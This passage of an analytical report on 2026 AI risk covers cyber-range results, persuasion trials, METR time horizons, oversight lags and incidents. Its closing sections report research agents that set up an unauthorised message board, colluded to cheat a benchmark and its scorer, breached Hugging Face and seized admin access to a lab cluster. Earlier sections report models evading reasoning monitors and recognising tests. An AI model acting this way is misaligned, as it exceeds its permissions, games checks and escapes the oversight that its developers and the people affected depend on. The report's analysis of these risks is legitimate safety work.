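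The trial is much weaker evidence about the most dangerous user or the newest model. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, while a determined group could spend months learning. They got access to GPT-5 only in the last few weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues say that newer tools built for biology make significantly fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, a task the models in the trial often failed at, and they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A developer classifying a 2026 model has to consider that worst case, so it could put the model in a high-risk category for biology without contradicting the trial.

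One precaution is to remove dangerous material from a model's training data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in October 2026 that this worked well for protein models with public weights, but that further training might undo it. In that case, the dangerous ability would only be latent.

### Attacks on simulated networks

In computer security, a model can carry out the whole attack itself, so the result doesn't depend on a novice's manual skill. AISI measures this with ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. The range called The Last Ones represents a company's network and requires 32 steps, from first surveying it to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that evaluators group the steps into nine milestones,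 so they can measure how far a model got even when it fails.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version also solved a second range, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed on that range.

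With only ten attempts each, a difference as large as 3 against 6 would occur by chance more than a third of the time if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. The success on the second range makes a real improvement more likely. The scores were still rising when the models reached AISI's limit on how much text they could process, so the results may understate what the models could have done with a higher limit.

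Neither range had active defenders. AISI points out that the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts, and it concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The effect of adding defenders would depend on how often they noticed an attack. Suppose they had a 5 percent chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, and stopped the attack whenever they did. Only 0.95^32, or 19 percent, of otherwise successful attacks would get through, so a model that finishes 6 of 10 undefended runs would finish about 12 percent of defended ones. If the chance of noticing each step were 0.5 percent, 85 percent of otherwise successful attacks would get through. Tests on the undefended range provide no evidence about which detection rate is more realistic.

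AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI announced that two models had done so. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs still allow for a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, but even that would be far better than GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on this range.

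Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the machines in these runs had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. Other conditions also favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the software lacked the latest security updates, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

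The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised AISI on the range. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An organisation with old software and nobody watching the alerts at night may therefore be as easy to break into as the range, or easier.

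Irregular, a security company, tests models on real software without planting any flaws in it. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used programs and mobile systems. However, the model failed most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none in the hardest category. Over two weeks, AISI staff also used several leading models to look for mistakes in a test copy of AISI's own research platform. They found several real ones, including a previously unknown flaw that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

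OpenAI's risk classifications rose over the same period. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as having High capability in computer security, and by September it had concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold for the next level, Critical. OpenAI's *path to astra* explains that the company strengthened its protections against abuse before releasing the model. These classifications determine which precautions a developer takes, and they can be justified before anyone knows how much damage a model would do. Irregular's results are consistent with this, since a model that fails on the hardest targets can still be dangerous to the many easier ones. The classification also describes the model without its safeguards, as AISI's tests do. Ordinary customers get a model that refuses many harmful requests, so the danger depends partly on how often attackers get around those refusals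 or steal the model.

### Arguing with strangers

Persuasion requires only a conversation, so a trial can come close to the real activity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Oxford, AISI and elsewhere, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for around 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. To isolate the effect of persuasion, they compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

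| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Four of the debaters were world champions, and the debaters chose the topics together. They did about eight hours of paid research, and the best persuader stood to win £1,000. The coaching let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

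The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Accuracy mattered much less than volume. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and false claims were about as closely associated with changed minds as true ones, so a campaign would lose little by lying, at least within one conversation.

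The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also offered participants in the donation experiment another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

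The lasting shift could still matter in a close election, but only if the AI reaches enough people. If a campaign held one such conversation with 1 percent of voters, and the lasting shift were 1.9 points, average opinion would move by about 0.02 points on the 100-point scale. The participants had also agreed to be in a study and were paid, whereas people outside a study can ignore a message from a stranger. Repeated conversations might sustain or add to the effect, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this. Such an effect would matter more, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

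### From success in a trial to damage

Test results carry over to real use most directly in computer security. The software in a test can be the same as the software in use, and an attacker could have used the flaws that models found in real products. However, the trials don't include a team trying to stop the attack. In persuasion, the immediate effect is real, but it fades and depends on access to an audience. Biology has the largest gap between test scores and practical results, and the oldest evidence in this section. Forecasts overestimated AI in biology, where Hong and colleagues expected it to more than double the success rate, and underestimated it in computer security, where AISI expected its test range to last the year. Neither a general rule that tests exaggerate danger nor one that they understate it would have held in both fields.

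Damage also depends on how many people attempt an attack. If N people try and each succeeds with probability s, the expected number of successes is N × s. These trials estimate s, or how much AI raises it, but AI could also raise N. In the biology trial, a larger share of participants with AI than without it started the tasks. However, they were paid volunteers working with a harmless virus, so the trial doesn't show how many people would try to cause a pandemic with AI. For cyberattacks, a successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy typically cost $168, so an attacker with working access to such a model could attempt a thousand small networks for roughly $168,000. With that many attempts, even a low success rate against defended networks might produce many victims.

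The risk of takeover cannot be estimated in the same way, because N would be the number of attempts by AI systems to gain control for their own purposes, and in these trials the researchers set the goals. The closest evidence on what models do without being asked comes from simulations that AISI ran in September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model may have detected the simulation and behaved differently, although in 10 of 122 runs of another test, agents working for AISI took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Exceeding the limits of a task still falls far short of trying to escape human control permanently.

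The other quantity, s, would be the system's chance of succeeding against everyone who tried to stop it, including governments. None of the trials included such opponents. Christiano's list of abilities includes breaking into networks and persuading people, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes make the first more plausible. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that a misaligned system might use persuasion on its auditors. But auditors would know they were dealing with an AI and could check its claims with colleagues, so a 13-point shift among strangers discussing British policy is a poor guide to how they would respond.

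## How far use, defence and oversight lag behind capability

A trial measures what a model can do at one moment, but the danger also depends on how quickly customers, defenders and overseers adjust. A six-month delay matters more when models improve fast, so a useful way to compare delays is by how much AI capability grows during each one.

### A yardstick for delays

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of that growth. It is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, which one can write as

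P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

P(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. H is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon of H × 0.25^(1/b), which is shorter than H. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data in October 2026 put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours at 50 percent but about 70 minutes at 80 percent.

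On METR's current fit, the 50 percent horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. In January, METR (2026) published a similar figure of 131 days, down from 165 on an older and smaller set of tasks. In May, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about 128 days, for the 80 percent horizon. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate benchmark, gives 4.8 months. If the trend continues, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(d/129) during a delay of d days, or about sevenfold in a year.

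METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, so the estimate of 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. Estimates also depend on how METR counts cheating. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. The doubling time is therefore based on models released up to April 2026, and applying it to later models is an extrapolation.

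In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

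The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent after allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Doublings at different points on the scale therefore don't represent equal amounts of progress or danger.

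### How people use what exists

In its January 2026 report on the capability overhang, OpenAI compared customers by how much reasoning the model did for them, measured in tokens. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all pay for the same plan, a user at the 95th percentile used 7 times as much reasoning as the median user. These heavy users requested almost 3 times as much reasoning per message, which implies that they also sent a little over twice as many messages. Across more than 70 countries, people in the leading countries used 3 times as much reasoning as people in the lagging ones.

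OpenAI conceded that such ratios do not measure how far anyone is from the most the model can do. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes needs little reasoning and would gain nothing from 7 times as much. If OpenAI released a model that could do twice as much and every customer carried on as before, the gap between what they do with the model and what it can do would grow, but the ratio would still be 7. If the heaviest users lost interest, the ratio would fall even though nobody was making fuller use of the model. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much reasoning as the median Plus subscriber, so even subscribers at the 95th percentile used only about half as much as people who know the product well.

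OpenAI published the comparison alongside an offer to help governments adopt its product, so it had a reason to present light use as a shortfall. Still, its figures show that 14 percent of monthly active paying users of ChatGPT Enterprise had never used reasoning and 12 percent had never used search.

The difference is just as large among the people who build the models, so price and ignorance don't explain all of it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Use had grown since September by 62 percent at the median and 105 percent at the 90th percentile.

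Part of the apparent adoption gap may exist because models can do things in tests that they can't do at work. On real research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35 percent. OpenAI's internal 50 percent horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, was therefore roughly four hours or less, well below METR's estimate for Mythos Preview half a year earlier. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of task that AI can complete in real research. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted.

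The comparison is not exact, because researchers choose what to delegate and may hand over harder work as agents improve. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which suits AI agents better than most office work does. Still, a firm may be wasting nothing by declining to use an agent that fails half the time. Low use can also be the product's fault. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Most of the feedback thezvi saw was negative, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models pleasant to use.

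Adoption among US firms is growing slowly. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026. At METR's rate, the time horizon would have grown 3.7-fold in those eight months. The adoption gap did not necessarily widen by the same factor, because the share of firms can't exceed 100 percent, while the time horizon has no upper limit. At half a percentage point a month, the share would not reach 50 percent until early 2031. The share also doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI or for what.

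### Copies, patches and laws

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that models with public weights were about 4 months behind the best private ones. In July, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months on computer security tasks. The hypothetical 5-month adaptation buffer in the earlier example is therefore realistic for this field.

Organisations repair software on a similar timescale. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they took 55 days after a patch was available to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Attackers typically began scanning the internet for such a flaw within five days. Firms have the most reason to fix the listed flaws quickly, so they probably take longer over others. The figures also predate models that find flaws in large numbers. Aspen Digital observed that Mythos and its rivals sped up discovery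 but not repair, which suggests that the backlog has grown since.

Legislatures take longer. METR's reference for laboratory staff on the main rules for advanced AI includes laws in California and New York. California legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act entered into force 39 months after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission had not anticipated in its draft.

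| Delay | Length | Doublings of the time horizon | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of known exploited flaws fixed (Verizon) | 55 days | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| Public weights behind private models (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 0.9 | 1.9 times |
| The same lag on security tasks (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | 0.9 to 1.7 | 1.9 to 3.1 times |
| California's SB 53, from bill to effect | 12 months | 2.8 | 7 times |
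| New York's RAISE Act, from bill to effect | 22 months | 5.2 | 36 times |

Patching can only just keep up with the spread of models. Suppose defenders with early access to a private model take 60 days to find a flaw and write the patch. Half of the affected organisations will have installed it 55 days later, on day 115. An equally capable model with public weights arrives about a week after that, while the other half are still exposed. If the public model lagged the private one by seven months, they would have another three months to install the patch.

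Laws can't change as fast as AI capabilities, but they don't always have to. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents whichever models they are building, so a sevenfold increase in the time horizon does not make it obsolete. A rule that listed particular abilities or set a fixed limit on computing power would become outdated much sooner.

Capability may also advance further during these delays than the table suggests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If time horizons also grew twice as fast, each delay in the table would cover twice as many doublings, and time horizons would increase about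 fiftyfold in a year.

### What overseers can see

Rules about safety frameworks depend on knowing what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, and calls this the "evaluation gap". Models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so a developer could release a model without discovering a dangerous ability.

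In a recent example, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Such monitoring has been one of the main ways to notice that a model is planning something it shouldn't. thezvi, who quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, accepts that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning. But he expects that reading the reasoning will soon be of little use where it matters most. OpenAI's results show that this safeguard is getting weaker, but not yet that it has stopped working.

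Monitors of written reasoning also miss whatever a model works out without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that, without written reasoning, the model could probably complete tasks that take a human 15 to 40 minutes about half the time. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra reached that level in 2026, around three years early. The new estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test. AISI's estimate for mathematics alone was 30 minutes. Leading models can still manage much longer tasks, of 16 hours or more, when they reason in writing, so longer projects probably still leave something for a monitor to read.

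Outsiders see much less than the developers do. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026, the company said it did not believe it had reached that point. It then gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data, including test scores for three models better than any the public had seen. METR attributed about 80 percent of the recent speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. This is just short of Anthropic's threshold, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be on either side.

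Outsiders cannot properly check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR has access only as long as company policy allows it, while requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and Congress.

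*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article published on 24 November 2026, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these unreleased models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. They also said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources said they were concerned because reinforcement learning makes capable models better at earning rewards by cheating, and because the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it.

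OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold models back even when doing so was costly. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) adds that OpenAI had announced six days earlier that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. Neither company announced a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the article appeared.

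Two dozen anonymous people are not a representative sample, since alarmed employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. Inc. Russia observes that nobody can independently judge how serious the threat is while the models' characteristics remain secret. But OpenAI's published results for GPT-6.2 Astra also suggest that oversight is falling behind capability, and a company has little to gain by reporting that its product has become harder to monitor. The claim is therefore well supported, though how far oversight has fallen behind in the unreleased models is unknown.

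Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii responded to the article by calling it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Even if Congress had introduced a bill that day and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, the law would not have taken effect until late 2027.

### Whether slow adoption protects people

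A wide adoption gap could make AI safer, because an ability that few people use does little harm, but it could make AI more dangerous if the people not using the ability are mostly defenders.

For cyberattacks, the data support the second possibility. OpenAI's figures show that a minority of users get far more out of the same product than the median user does. An attacker needs only to be in that minority, so low average use offers little protection. Defence depends on wider adoption, because each organisation has to repair its own systems and the slow majority determines how many stay exposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals use an AI tool against 10,000 firms. They break into 30 percent of the firms that don't use AI to find and fix their own flaws, and 5 percent of those that do. If 22 percent of firms use AI in this way, the criminals break into 2,450 firms. If 50 percent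 do, they break into 1,750. Firms would be worse off overall only if wider adoption also increased attacks by more than 40 percent. The 22 percent is likely an overestimate, because most firms that use AI probably don't use it for security.

This conclusion is tentative because neither OpenAI's figures nor the Census survey separates attackers from defenders. Some important defenders are also among the heaviest users. When Mozilla used Mythos Preview to patch its software, everyone who installed the update benefited without having to adopt AI themselves.

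In biology, shallow use may still give some protection. An attacker who used AI as casually as many novices in the laboratory trial did would miss some of the help it could give. More use of chatbots by ordinary firms would add little protection, because it would not produce vaccines or screen DNA orders. Slow adoption also reduces accidents of every kind, since an agent can't damage hospital systems it has never been connected to.

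None of this helps much against takeover, because the companies that develop AI also use it most intensively. Their researchers run many agents at once and work with models that nobody else has.

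## What the incidents of 2026 show

Several of those unreleased models caused trouble in 2026, in ways that test parts of both arguments. If most of the risk comes while defences lag, a dangerous capability should appear with little warning, spread within months and leave defenders with more work than they can finish. If takeover is the greater risk, there should be early signs of AI systems gaining access nobody gave them, probably inside the companies with the strongest models. Both patterns appeared between April and July, and the known damage was small.

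### Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not sell it to the public. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that Anthropic later added about 150 more. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

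The improvement was sudden. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete working attack the next morning.

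The ability to do this came with general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently; Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for it. Only a month earlier, the company had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This fits the first step of the argument about lagging defences.

Carlini and colleagues still expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, because they will be able to use such models to fix flaws before software ships. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, they point to earlier automated tools for finding flaws, which eventually helped defenders more than attackers. But they warn that the transition "may be tumultuous" and that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly.

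It is unclear how long the head start lasted. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done almost as well as Mythos on AISI's simulated company network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' lead was disappearing faster than expected. According to The Decoder, AISI saw a broader trend of models becoming able to attack computers as a by-product of general progress. If so, every leading developer will probably build models with this ability, whether or not it intends to.

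However, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version defenders received was much stronger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write attacks. It estimated that the defenders' version was 7 months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The defenders' version was therefore about four months ahead of GPT-5.5, its closest rival, at writing attacks, but the intervals overlap and the real difference may have been much smaller.

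Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws is less certain. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws mainly because they searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that the model is better than others at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models already on sale, and withholding Mythos Preview mainly made them harder to exploit.

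By July, OpenAI's models were finding and exploiting unknown flaws in another company's live systems without human direction. Anthropic's lead over other leading developers had therefore probably shrunk a great deal, or disappeared, within about three months.

### What defenders fixed

Anthropic also used its models to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

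| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 164 days, or about 3 a day, while Anthropic reported 21 a day. At that rate of patching, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years even if nobody reported another flaw.

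These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many of the reports were too recent for a patch to be due. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some are probably false alarms. But thousands of candidates were still unreviewed. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 in total, and outside firms had examined 6,376, of which they confirmed 94 percent.

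The bottleneck is the human work of confirming each flaw, reporting it and writing a patch, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that repair their own software did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale. For them, having staff who could change the code mattered more than having the best model.

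Anthropic's count of serious flaws should also be discounted somewhat. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the affected software's maintainers about five months into the project. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude put 91.5 percent in the two most serious categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3 percent there. Anthropic's own review in May had confirmed the high rating for only 62 percent of 1,752 flaws. Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 patches, while the detailed ledger behind it listed 202. His employer, VulnCheck, has an interest in the subject because it sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can compare the two patch totals.

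Mythos Preview therefore supports the claims that dangerous capabilities arrive early and spread quickly, and that repair is slow. It provides much less evidence about how much harm follows. By June, sceptics were pointing out that GPT-5.5 had launched without causing a catastrophe. This is evidence against only very high estimates of the danger. Even with the 1 percent monthly chance of disaster in the earlier example, there would be a 98 percent chance of two months passing without one.

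### The Hugging Face breach

The July breach began with a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an AI agent must exploit a given software flaw to obtain a secret string of characters. The test's creators told Epoch AI that probably only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws can be exploited this way, so hundreds of tasks may have no legitimate solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks.

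To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without many of the protections it gives to customers. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that it never intended to release. On 8 July, one agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board, although OpenAI had not allowed the agents to communicate. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

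OpenAI invited two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research to study what the agents did, and they spent six days working at the company (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

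Within four hours, the agents had a way to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answer. In the agents' written reasoning, the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access that they could share. The inference was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the program checked only the answer. The attack did not raise the agents' scores.

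Between 10 and 13 July, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's internal messaging platform. Some also copied private test data to a public page. OpenAI reports that the breach did not affect its own customers' data. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's network. By 19 July, they had full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the isolated computers on which such tests run.

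Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert about unusual activity on its network. It made the connection the next day, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

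OpenAI could have noticed the problem much earlier. An agent in a training run left a message for others on 12 May, 69 days before the company traced the breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team removed their access and rebuilt the affected system, which also erased the message board. The people in charge did not know what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and the agents had a new board by 8 July.

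OpenAI had the evidence but did not put it together. It says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also finds that the model is over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's instructions and harness. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after the incident. It had also improved its monitors specifically to recognise the behaviour in this incident, so the monitors may be less effective against new behaviour.

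### A containment failure or most of a takeover attempt

On the milder reading, OpenAI ran a dangerous test with weak containment and the damage was limited. When it first disclosed its involvement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was somewhat cautiously exploring what it could do.

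The agents were also divided. Some left the message board, writing that the attack was unethical. One agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another rejected the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. A few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. People regained control once they knew what was happening, so the breach is a near-term harm by the definition used here.

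Christiano interprets the breach as having most of the elements of a takeover attempt, but not the aim of full control. The sequence of events fits this interpretation. Agents found that they could not get what training had taught them to seek, acquired access that nobody had given them, pooled what they learned, and gained control of computers that supported their own test.

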